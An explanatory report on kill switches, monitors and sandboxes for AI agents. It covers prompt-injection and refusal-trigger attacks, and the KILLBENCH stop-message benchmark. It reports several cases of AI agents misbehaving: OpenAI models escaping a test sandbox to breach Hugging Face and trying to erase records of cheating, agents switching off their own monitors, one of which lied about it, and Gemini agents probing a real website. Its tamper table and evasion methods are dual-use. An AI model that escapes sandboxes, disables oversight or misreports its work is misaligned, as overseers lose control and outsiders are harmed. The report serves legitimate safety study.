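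OpenAI also monitors agents that other companies build on its models. *Misalignment monitoring*, its guide for those companies, warns that an action may be complete before the monitor notices a problem, and that stopping the agent does not undo the action. The monitor can also miss problems or flag legitimate work. Depending on how the customer connects to the model, OpenAI can automatically stop a conversation or only send an alert about it, and the system does not cover one of OpenAI's interfaces.

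If the same company trained an AI agent and the model that monitors it, the two may have the same blind spots, and the monitor might fail to report an agent that resembles it.

The agent, its user and outsiders can each influence some of these controls:

| Control | The agent | The user | An outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Can exploit flaws in any software it can reach | Often decides what to let the agent reach | Can plant harmful material in files that the user brings inside |
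| Permission prompt | Can describe an action misleadingly | Can approve without reading, or turn prompts off | Can make a harmful step look routine |
| Hook | Can change it if the settings are within reach | Writes and removes hooks | Can supply hooks with a shared project |
| Log | Can alter any copy it has permission to edit | Can often delete copies on their own computer | Usually has to break in first |
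| Monitor | Can remove it from code it is editing | Can sometimes choose whether to use it | Can try prompt injection on a monitor that is an AI model |

How well a control resists tampering depends largely on where it runs. A log on a separate server, to which the agent can only add entries, is far harder to falsify than a file in the agent's working folder.

### Flaws in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on a developer's own computer. Users can define hooks in a settings file inside a project, and everyone who downloads the project gets the same hooks. This is convenient for a team, but it also lets a stranger who publishes a project write hooks for the people who download it.

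*Caught in the Hook*, by Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point, describes flaws in Claude Code. A malicious project could make the program run an attacker's commands as soon as a developer opened it. Claude Code was also supposed to ask the user before starting outside tools, but settings in the project could override this step, according to a summary by Check Point. A third flaw could expose the developer's access key for Anthropic's models. A thief with that key might also have reached files that the developer's colleagues shared.

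The prompts failed because a project could change the rules used to inspect it. A safer design ignores a project's settings until the user chooses to trust it, and keeps the most important rules where no project can change them.

Check Point worked with Anthropic on the repairs. All three flaws have been fixed, according to the blog post *git clone && Enjoy Your New Backdoor* (2026), which rates the severity of one at 8.7 out of 10. Check Point Research found that project files could also trigger commands in a version of OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI's fix stops a project from quietly pointing Codex to the project's own settings.

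### Attacks through what an agent reads

An agent can take instructions from the material it is examining, so an attacker may not need a flaw in the settings. In *Friendly Fire*, an August 2026 brief from the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf tested this on agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. They asked the agents to check untrusted code for security problems, a use that AI companies often advertise. They could make an agent run an attacker's code on the user's machine by putting a prompt injection in the material. The agents' existing safeguards did not stop the attack.

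The victim of such an attack is someone trying to be careful, as LiteLLM's developers were when they ran Trivy.

Milanov and Khlaaf think better models won't solve the problem, because a language model cannot reliably distinguish the material it is reading from the instructions it should follow. They advise governments and companies not to use agents in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. They also advise against any agent that reads untrusted material while it can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. They think asking a person to approve each action is not enough, because busy people who see many prompts stop giving them much thought.

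Their demonstration shows that the attack can work, but not how often. The advice is also very broad, since reading other people's code and running commands is most of what a coding agent does. A strict sandbox might be a reasonable compromise. An agent that inspects suspicious code on a disposable machine, with no passwords or network connection, can still be tricked, but the attacker gains much less. The attacker might persuade it to report that dangerous code is safe, so someone would have to check its conclusions.

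The brief includes no reply from Anthropic or OpenAI. In a report on another incident that month, OpenAI took nearly the opposite view of AI in cyber defence. It expected attackers to use groups of agents and called for "deeper adoption of AI for defensive purposes".

### The escape from OpenAI's test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

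According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents had no direct internet access but could get software packages from an internal server. This server could reach the internet, and agents exploited previously unknown flaws in it to get out of the sandbox.

The agents were looking for the answers to the test, which they guessed Hugging Face might have. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of the tasks may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised on the package server. One model was mainly responsible. OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent, and had rewarded it during training for some earlier uses of tools it was not supposed to touch.

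From 11 to 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face later rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials, and found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Members of Congress cited the breach when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July.

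### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on the package server, and by 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity around that time. On 27 June a security tool detected suspicious network traffic, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

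On 4 July the agents' heavy use made the package server unavailable, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The responders took the server offline, blocked the routes they knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The next day agents got onto the internet again through a different flaw.

The sandbox was flawed, and the agents inside it were the attackers. The monitors worked better and raised alarms in June and early July, before the breach of Hugging Face, but the people who had to act on those alarms did not stop the agents for long enough. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time.

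Another alert, on 19 July, led OpenAI to stop the test. A day later it linked its agents to the break-in Hugging Face had made public on 16 July. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the model mainly responsible, a research prototype it had never planned to release.

By then agents had broken into some of OpenAI's internal systems too. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An intruder might use such credentials to stop a monitor from detecting activity, but here the tool still raised the alarm.

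According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI Agents* (2026), OpenAI found that agents also sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their work so that the automated graders would not notice the cheating. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. It found little evidence that the agents had tried to deceive human reviewers.

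Most of this account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in how the story looked, but outsiders examined part of the evidence. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI for their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They too describe a multi-day hack that agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

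### What might have contained the agents

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its commercial products would have made a large difference. In early experiments, auto-review flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record of the incident that the company tested. The instructions and software that customers get also made the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI ran these tests itself, after it knew what to look for. Still, auto-review has a clear advantage over the alert in June because it can block an action without waiting for a person to decide whether the alert is serious.

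OpenAI has since tightened the sandbox, first by cutting off all outgoing network access from the research environment and removing its package server. It also required every workload there to run inside a small virtual machine, a simulated computer that is harder to escape than the containers used before. The company now wants several independent controls, so that an agent has to defeat all of them at once. As with the shutdown valves, this works only if the controls don't share a weakness, and many of OpenAI's tests had used the same credentials for the package server.

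In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models did not have to break out of a sandbox, because a configuration mistake in another company's test environment had given them access to the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Anthropic blamed partly its own security and partly the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A test at the UK AI Security Institute supports the second explanation. The testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, so it had no network barrier to escape, and it still took unauthorised actions against real targets online. A correctly configured sandbox would have prevented the harm in the first three cases without changing how the models behaved.

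### Agents that weakened their own monitors

On 3 October 2026 an OpenAI agent repairing a testing system switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages during a search of Slack, the workplace chat service, and it treated this as a reason to silence the alerts, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

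Three days later OpenAI discovered a second case. An agent moving a program had removed its connection to a monitor so that the code would match an example, then falsely told its user that it had not removed the monitor. The first agent ran on GPT-6.1 Sol and the second on GPT-6 Astra, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

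Neither agent is known to have exploited a security flaw. The monitoring was part of the software they were working on, so they could change it. They disabled it in the course of their work and did not admit doing so.

OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents were too determined to finish their tasks. It is also investigating whether the models tend to evade monitoring, and said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. Over-persistence fits the first case fairly well, since the agent had an instruction that it could interpret as applying to the alerts. The false denial in the second case is harder to explain this way. The second agent is also unlikely to have overlooked the monitor, because OpenAI says that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, although agents do sometimes misreport their work by mistake.

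If an agent disables its monitor, the security team loses its warnings, whatever the motive. One remedy is to run the monitor outside the code that the agent can edit. Another is to have the monitor send a keep-alive signal, and to pause the agent or alert a person if the signal stops, though this will cause some false alarms. OpenAI says it is making monitoring harder for models to disable and developing tests of whether models tend to evade it.

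### Evidence that models leave monitors alone

Google's results are more reassuring. Dragan and Popa (2026) reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that the company's new model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. These tests examine the tendency to sabotage monitoring more directly than OpenAI's two incidents, which arose in ordinary work and do not show how often such incidents happen. But a model that resists an obvious temptation may still remove a monitor when a routine instruction seems to allow it, as OpenAI's agents did.

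A model that leaves monitors alone may still ignore other limits. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported that, in a November test, about 40 Gemini 4 Argon agents probed a research organisation's real website for passwords after being given an impossible task and told never to give up (凤凰网, 2026).

OpenAI reported in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. It also reported that Astra did better in tests of whether it respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised task. However, Astra was the model that removed its monitor in October.

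The number of flags also depends on how much a monitor can see. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors check it for signs of bad intentions. The Stack reported that OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in how well this works for Astra compared with earlier models. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to the monitor missing more, although a monitor can usually see an agent's actions too.

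Developers can also damage this kind of monitoring by accident. According to Dragan and Popa, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during one training run. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, which looked like an improvement, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

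### Reading a model's internal activity

If written reasoning becomes less informative, developers may have to examine a language model's activations, the large sets of numbers it passes through many layers of calculation. Researchers can sometimes identify what these numbers represent, and have built tools that translate them into text. Such a tool might reveal that a model has detected a rule against an action even if the rule never appears in its written reasoning.

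Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, has made this a priority. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team now focuses more on work that could improve safety within about 18 months and less on fully explaining a model's mechanisms, which has proved difficult.

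Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on these tools, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, they can supplement sandboxes and other monitors, and help investigators work out why an agent misbehaved. The tools also require access to the model's activations. Customers who use Claude over the internet don't have that access, so they have to rely on Anthropic to run the monitor and tell them what it finds.

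## Refusal triggers and stop messages in language models

A language model can also stop itself by refusing a request. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help building a bomb. Many also add a guardrail, a separate program or model that checks the model's input and output and can cut off a reply. A refusal can end a task just as a kill switch can, and because a model reads text from many people besides its user, a stranger may be able to trigger a refusal.

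Some refusals are mistakes, or false trips. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) uses the term "refusal triggers" for harmless cues that a model comes to associate with refusal during safety training. For example, a model that has learned to refuse questions about killing people might also refuse to explain how to kill a frozen program. Someone who deliberately causes false trips can make a model useless to other people, a form of denial-of-service attack.

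### Anthropic's test string

Anthropic's Claude models can stop partway through an answer when a guardrail detects a possible breach of the company's policies. The program using Claude then has to remove the offending passage from the conversation. Otherwise Claude keeps refusing, because the program resends the earlier conversation with each new request.

Developers need to check that their programs handle refusals properly, preferably without writing a dangerous request. An earlier version of *Handle streaming refusals*, an Anthropic guide for developers, therefore included a fixed string of characters that made Claude refuse. Antivirus companies similarly offer a harmless file that their scanners always flag, so customers can check that the scanners work.

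Claude could also react to the string when an attacker planted it in a web page, a support ticket or a shared chat, according to Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*. A single copy could block a conversation until someone removed the string. Frichette considered this a risk in how developers build on Claude, not a vulnerability in Claude itself. Anthropic could probably have avoided the problem by putting the test in a separate setting that only the developer controls.

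Some people used the string defensively. In *Blocking Claude*, Aphyr describes adding it to every page of a personal blog to try to reduce spam written by language models. But Olejnik points out in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* that if a company uses Claude to audit documents, someone could put the string in a document to end the audit before any checks ran. The record might then look like that of a normal, completed audit. Olejnik advises companies to treat such a stop as "assessment incomplete" and check the document another way.

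Frichette reports that by May 2026 Anthropic had changed Claude so that the string no longer worked. The current version of Anthropic's guide *Handle streaming refusals* does not mention the string. Refusals now come with a category and a short explanation, and developers can have another Claude model retry the request. The guide also warns that a refusal counts as a successful response, so a company that monitors only its error rate will miss refusals.

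### The agent that Wikipedia's editors stopped

In early March 2026, volunteers at Wikipedia noticed that an account called TomWikiAssist was creating articles with AI, which the site's rules prohibited. The account belonged to an agent built on Claude. An editor posted the test string where the agent would read it, and the agent stopped responding, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*.

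*The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), a post on the agent's own blog, reports that the agent's session ended without an error message whenever it fetched its Wikipedia talk page. The logs recorded violations of Anthropic's usage policy, which suggested that the agent had done something wrong. Removing its Wikipedia task did not help, and finding the cause took 12 hours. The operator then changed the code to replace the refusal string before Claude could read it, and cleared the stored conversation.

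When an editor tried the string again some days later, nothing happened. The agent complained on its talk page of "targeted interference". Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) reports that the kill switch didn't work, but this seems to describe only the second attempt. The operator, Bryan Jacobs, objected to the editors' use of the kill switch and called the ban an overreaction. He also said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, so its blog is hardly an independent source.

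Blocking the account worked better. Wikipedia's editors first blocked it from editing articles and later from editing its talk page. Those blocks ran on Wikipedia's servers, where Jacobs could not change them.

### Making safety filters reject harmless requests

Anthropic could disable one trigger string, but Claude would still refuse dangerous requests, and removing that tendency would make it less safe. Researchers had already shown in 2024 that an attacker could exploit the same tendency in other models.

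*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) describes an attack that makes a safety filter reject requests it should allow. Most earlier work on these filters dealt with jailbreaks, which get a model to produce something it should refuse. The attack assumes that someone can add text to the template that a user's software wraps around each request, perhaps by exploiting a flaw in the software. A search program altered this text until it was short and looked fairly innocent but still made the filter reject the request. An attacker with that much access could break the software instead, but the user would be more likely to notice.

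The researchers tested the attack on three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's guardrail model, and on the chatbots Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The harmless requests included general questions, maths problems and programming tasks. An attacker with access to the inner workings of Llama Guard 3 could make it reject more than 97% of these requests by adding about 30 characters. The newest Llama Guard was more vulnerable than the first.

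Attackers who could only send requests and see the answers did less well. Depending on where they put the text, they blocked 51% to 87% of requests on Llama Guard 3, 16% to 53% on GPT-3.5 and 12% to 16% on GPT-4o. The attack worked less well when the text appeared at a random place in the request. Zhang and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's resistance to step-by-step reasoning, but this is doubtful because OpenAI did not design GPT-4o to reason at length before answering.

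Two existing defences reduced the attack's success but made the filter much less accurate. With either one, the filter caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and wrongly blocked more than 10% of safe ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tried corrupting models through fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. After training on a few examples of needless refusals, GPT-3.5 rejected 78% of harmless requests that contained an ordinary-looking trigger sentence, while GPT-4o rejected 12.5%.

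Other attacks do not require access to the user's software. Many companies connect a model to a retrieval system, which searches a collection of documents and gives the model the most relevant ones. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) describes "blocker" documents that keep such a system from answering a particular question. In *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025), Suo, Shang and colleagues planted documents that drew the model's attention to a forbidden request, so that it refused the user's ordinary question. With GPT-4, the attack blocked 79% of the targeted questions in one collection and about 25% in two others. The attacker had to anticipate the questions. All eight models in the study are now old.

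Newer systems still have this weakness. In June 2026, Schneier reported in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* that real malware carried text about nuclear and biological weapons, apparently to make AI scanners refuse to examine it. Cohen (2026) found in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* that this worked on some commercial AI products but not others, and advised companies never to treat a scanner's refusal as a sign that a file is safe. Better resistance to prompt injection may not solve this, because the attack doesn't need a guardrail to obey the planted text, only to recognise it as dangerous, as it is designed to do.

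An attacker can also overload a guardrail. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes planted text that makes a guardrail model reason at great length, which made some systems take up to 148 times as long to respond. One poisoned document could also slow other agents that shared the guardrail. The attack causes a false trip if the system blocks every action until the guardrail finishes, or a failure on demand if the system lets actions through when the guardrail runs out of time.

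### KILLBENCH: can a web page stop a harmful agent?

The same weakness might be useful against an agent that is doing harm. Lee, Kim and Park (2025) test this in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* with KILLBENCH, a benchmark they published in November 2025 and have since revised with newer models. They define an external AI kill switch as a mechanism that halts an agent's task using only signals in its surroundings, such as text on a web page or in a tool's output. An internal kill switch changes the model or the system that runs it, which requires privileged access. A website owner rarely has such access to a visiting agent.

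The benchmark covers agents that browse the web. It has 550 harmful requests in eight categories, including harassment, misinformation, collecting personal data and scanning websites for security flaws. The researchers worded the requests to get past the models' own refusals, and ran everything on test websites. They used four kinds of agent:

- an ordinary agent that reads text;
- one that can also interpret images;
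- one whose operator has told it to ignore stop messages on web pages;
- one built on an "uncensored" model, from which someone has removed the safety training.

The first three ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, and the fourth on a version of Qwen3.5.

Each agent found one of four types of stop message on the second page it visited. The first type ordered the agent to stop, and the second warned that it was breaking the law. The third was a string that a computer had optimised to cause refusals. The fourth, AutoGuard, was a message that an automated search had found to work on a range of other models. It is meant to convince the model that its task is illegitimate.

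Agents sometimes refused a task before they saw the message, so the researchers corrected for this. Let *I* be the share of trials in which the agent refuses beforehand, and *K* the share in which it stops as soon as it meets the message. The halt rate is then

*K* / (1 − *I*).

If an agent refuses 40 tasks out of 100 on its own and the message immediately stops 30 of the other 60, the halt rate is 50%. Lee and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 agents 250 harmless tasks to see whether the messages would stop those too.

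| Message | Average halt rate on harmful tasks, all agents | Harmless tasks completed, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Direct order to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Computer-optimised string | 3.7% | 48.4% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |

Individual results varied widely around the averages. AutoGuard stopped 98% of harmful tasks on the Grok agent that could interpret images. It stopped only 16% among agents told to ignore such messages, and a direct order stopped 8%. Averaged over all four messages, the halt rate was 46% for GPT-5.2 but 9% for Gemma 4, which also almost never refused a harmful task on its own.

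AutoGuard still stopped the uncensored agent in 39% of trials, and the direct order stopped it in 36%. Lee and colleagues think that removing a model's safety training makes it less likely to refuse users but no less likely to follow instructions it finds on a page. The legal warning stopped this agent in only 0.2% of trials, presumably because it relies on the model's tendency to avoid breaking the law.

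A direct order made almost all harmless tasks fail, which Lee and colleagues call a denial of service rather than a kill switch. AutoGuard did less damage, but GPT-5.2 still failed nearly three quarters of the harmless tasks it would otherwise have completed. A website could limit the damage by placing the message only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or bulk downloads.

Halt rates in real use would probably be lower, because KILLBENCH guarantees that an agent sees the message unless it refuses first. If only half of harmful agents read the relevant page, a halt rate of 47% would fall to about 24%. The researchers ran each test once and did not measure whether stopping the agent prevented the harm. They also created the harmful agents by giving models harmful requests, so the results may not apply to a model that pursues its own aims and has reasons to avoid being stopped.

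### The dilemma of open stop messages

If an agent obeys stop messages in the material it reads, anyone who can write there can stop it, much as anyone with a suitable transmitter could stop the Polish trains. Making the agent ignore these messages prevents this, but then nobody can use them to stop it, including its operators.

Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues note in *Say Shibboleth* (2026) that developers increasingly train models and build agent software to resist prompt injection. A stop message from a stranger is a prompt injection even when the stranger means well, so better protection against hijacking will tend to make such messages less effective.

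Stop messages are also least reliable against criminals. A criminal can tell an agent to ignore the messages, which greatly reduced their effect in KILLBENCH, or filter them out, as Jacobs did with Anthropic's string. Operators who mean no harm are less likely to do either. The messages could still help when an agent goes wrong without its operator's knowledge, but vandals could also use them to interrupt useful agents.

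As a compromise, an agent could treat an unverified stop message as a warning and pause until its operator decides what to do. This would help honest operators who have lost track of an agent. But a vandal could still cause repeated delays and wear down operators' trust in the warnings, as false trips do in an industrial plant.

### Would authentication help?

Lee and colleagues call their messages a stopgap because websites lack an "authenticated agent-access channel" for stating rules that agents must follow. A stop message could, for example, carry a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Like a railway's stop command, it would also need protection against copying and reuse, and it would have to name the intended agent.

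The software around the model, not the model, should check the signature. A model may accept a web page's false claim to carry a valid signature, but a conventional program can do the calculation and reject the claim. If the signature is valid, the program could halt the agent without the model's cooperation, which would also remove the large differences KILLBENCH found between models.

Requiring signatures on stop messages would largely prevent strangers from stopping useful agents, as long as the keys stayed secret. A signature shows who sent a message but not whether they had a good reason, so agents would also need rules about whose orders to obey. A website could reasonably be allowed to stop an agent on its own pages, but it can often do that already by blocking the agent's account. Stopping the agent everywhere would require a key with much broader authority.

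Authentication protects much less against malicious operators, because someone who runs the agent's software can delete the check. A company that provides a model over the internet could enforce the check on its own servers, but it can't do this when the operator runs a downloaded copy on their own computer.

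## Off switches held by suppliers of AI models and chips

In 2026 the US Department of Defense excluded Anthropic's Claude models from its systems, at first largely because officials feared that the company could disable them during a military operation. A year earlier, China's internet regulator had questioned the American chipmaker Nvidia about whether it could disable chips it sold to Chinese customers. Both companies denied having a kill switch, and neither government has publicly shown that one existed. A supplier that cannot switch off its current product still has some power over its customers, because they depend on it for the next version.

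### The disagreement over permitted uses

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon had its own versions, called Claude Gov, from March 2025, and that July it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for this work but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding that they should.

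In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the department's head, called these concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the military.

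Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as an essential supplier.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that he had no authority to impose that ban, and the government later conceded this in court. The formal designation followed on 3 March, and the Pentagon's offices had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

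Some government agencies cut off their own access to Claude within hours. The government had feared that Anthropic would be the one to withdraw it suddenly.

### The claim that Anthropic could disable Claude

The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". On 17 March he told the court that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to do something like this.

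His main evidence was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports in the court record that Anthropic had raised concerns with the software company Palantir about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to interfere.

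Michael also said that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, swore that nobody at the company had asked for such a role. She added that the Pentagon had never mentioned during the negotiations that it feared a shutdown, AIChief reports.

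Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, replied under oath that once a copy of Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot log in to it, read what users type, change it or shut it down. The copy does not change by itself. Anthropic can only offer a new model to replace it, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test first. Both the government and the cloud provider would have to approve an update, according to LLMBase.

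The government did not rebut this. Michael's second declaration, a week after the first, dropped the claim about a shutdown during an operation and discussed only updates. Government lawyers later wrote that access to a running model was "not DoW's true concern" (DoW is the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department). They said the danger was that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. They also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so the case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether the company could be trusted.

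### How the supplier's power depends on where a model runs

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can close an account, replace the model or add a filter at any time. It can also withdraw the model from everyone, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. These controls can also trigger by mistake. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency's suppliers to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests the refusals were malicious.

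If a cloud company runs the model, the developer's power to shut off the service depends on the arrangement between them. Some cloud services keep the developer out of the systems that run its model. The developer would then have to ask the cloud company to stop the service, while the cloud company could stop it without the developer, so a customer worried about an off switch has to consider both suppliers.

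A developer cannot send a stop command to a model on a closed government network because it has no connection to that network. A supplier could in principle build in a keep-alive signal, such as a licence that expires, but Ramasamy denied that Claude had any remote kill switch.

| Where the model runs | What the developer can do immediately | What it can do through the next version |
|---|---|---|
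| Developer's own servers | Block users, add filters, change or withdraw the model | Change anything, without the customer's approval |
| Cloud provider's servers | Depends on its access; it may have to ask the provider to act | Withhold it or change its behaviour |
| Closed government network | Nothing, unless the copy needs outside permission to run | Withhold it or change its behaviour, subject to the government's tests |

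Claude can also refuse a task on a closed network, because the tendency to refuse is part of the model. The monitor on Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and it cannot intervene. Anthropic's contract terms have no technical effect either. But the appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

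The fear of a poisoned update has some technical basis. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to behave normally until a hidden cue appeared and then write insecure code. Standard safety training often failed to remove this behaviour. Such a trigger would need no connection to the outside world, much like the logic bomb Davis Lu left at Eaton. The Pentagon's testers might miss it because they can try only a small fraction of possible inputs.

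This risk applies to every supplier of AI models, however, and nobody has shown that Anthropic planned anything of the kind. The Pentagon could reduce the risk by keeping the old version of a model until the new one has proved reliable, and by having another company's model ready. Neither measure would help much if the version already in use contained a trigger.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had issued two designations under different laws. One of these laws, section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation in San Francisco, where Judge Rita Lin suspended it on 26 March and set it aside on 27 August.

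Lin concluded that section 3252 deals with covert acts, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

Lin also thought the stated reasons were a pretext. The Pentagon's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written this one himself. The day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a new contract. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

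The other designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends challenges to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. As MeriTalk explains, defence contractors therefore still could not use Anthropic's models on Pentagon contracts. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

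On 25 September the court upheld this designation by two votes to one. The majority read the 2018 law as covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. It accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that motive did not matter.

Anthropic argued that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

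Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside terms such as "sabotage", and she thought the word should cover only deliberate, deceptive subversion. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority's reading could apply well beyond Anthropic, because every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulation, the government can exclude a supplier without first finding a kill switch. AFPI, a think tank aligned with Trump, similarly argued in a brief to the court that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter a critical technology can put operations at risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage.

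AFPI's point about dependence is reasonable, because an army that relies on a single model has a problem if the supplier withdraws it for any reason. But dependence is a stronger argument for having a second supplier or buying elsewhere, which Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do, than for branding the company a security risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, saying that it gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation under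 the 2018 law remains in force, but the one under section 3252 does not.

### California's review of federal designations

On 30 March 2026, four days after Lin first suspended the section 3252 designation, Governor Gavin Newsom issued California's *Executive Order N-5-26*. The order requires the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal designation of a company as a supply chain risk. If the officer considers a designation improper, two state departments must issue guidance so that state agencies can easily keep buying from the company.

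The order affects only the state's own purchases and cannot remove a federal designation. It applies to "new" designations, so it may not cover the ones Anthropic had received earlier that month. A company that lost its federal customers could keep the state as a large customer, but a defence contractor in California would still have to obey the Pentagon.

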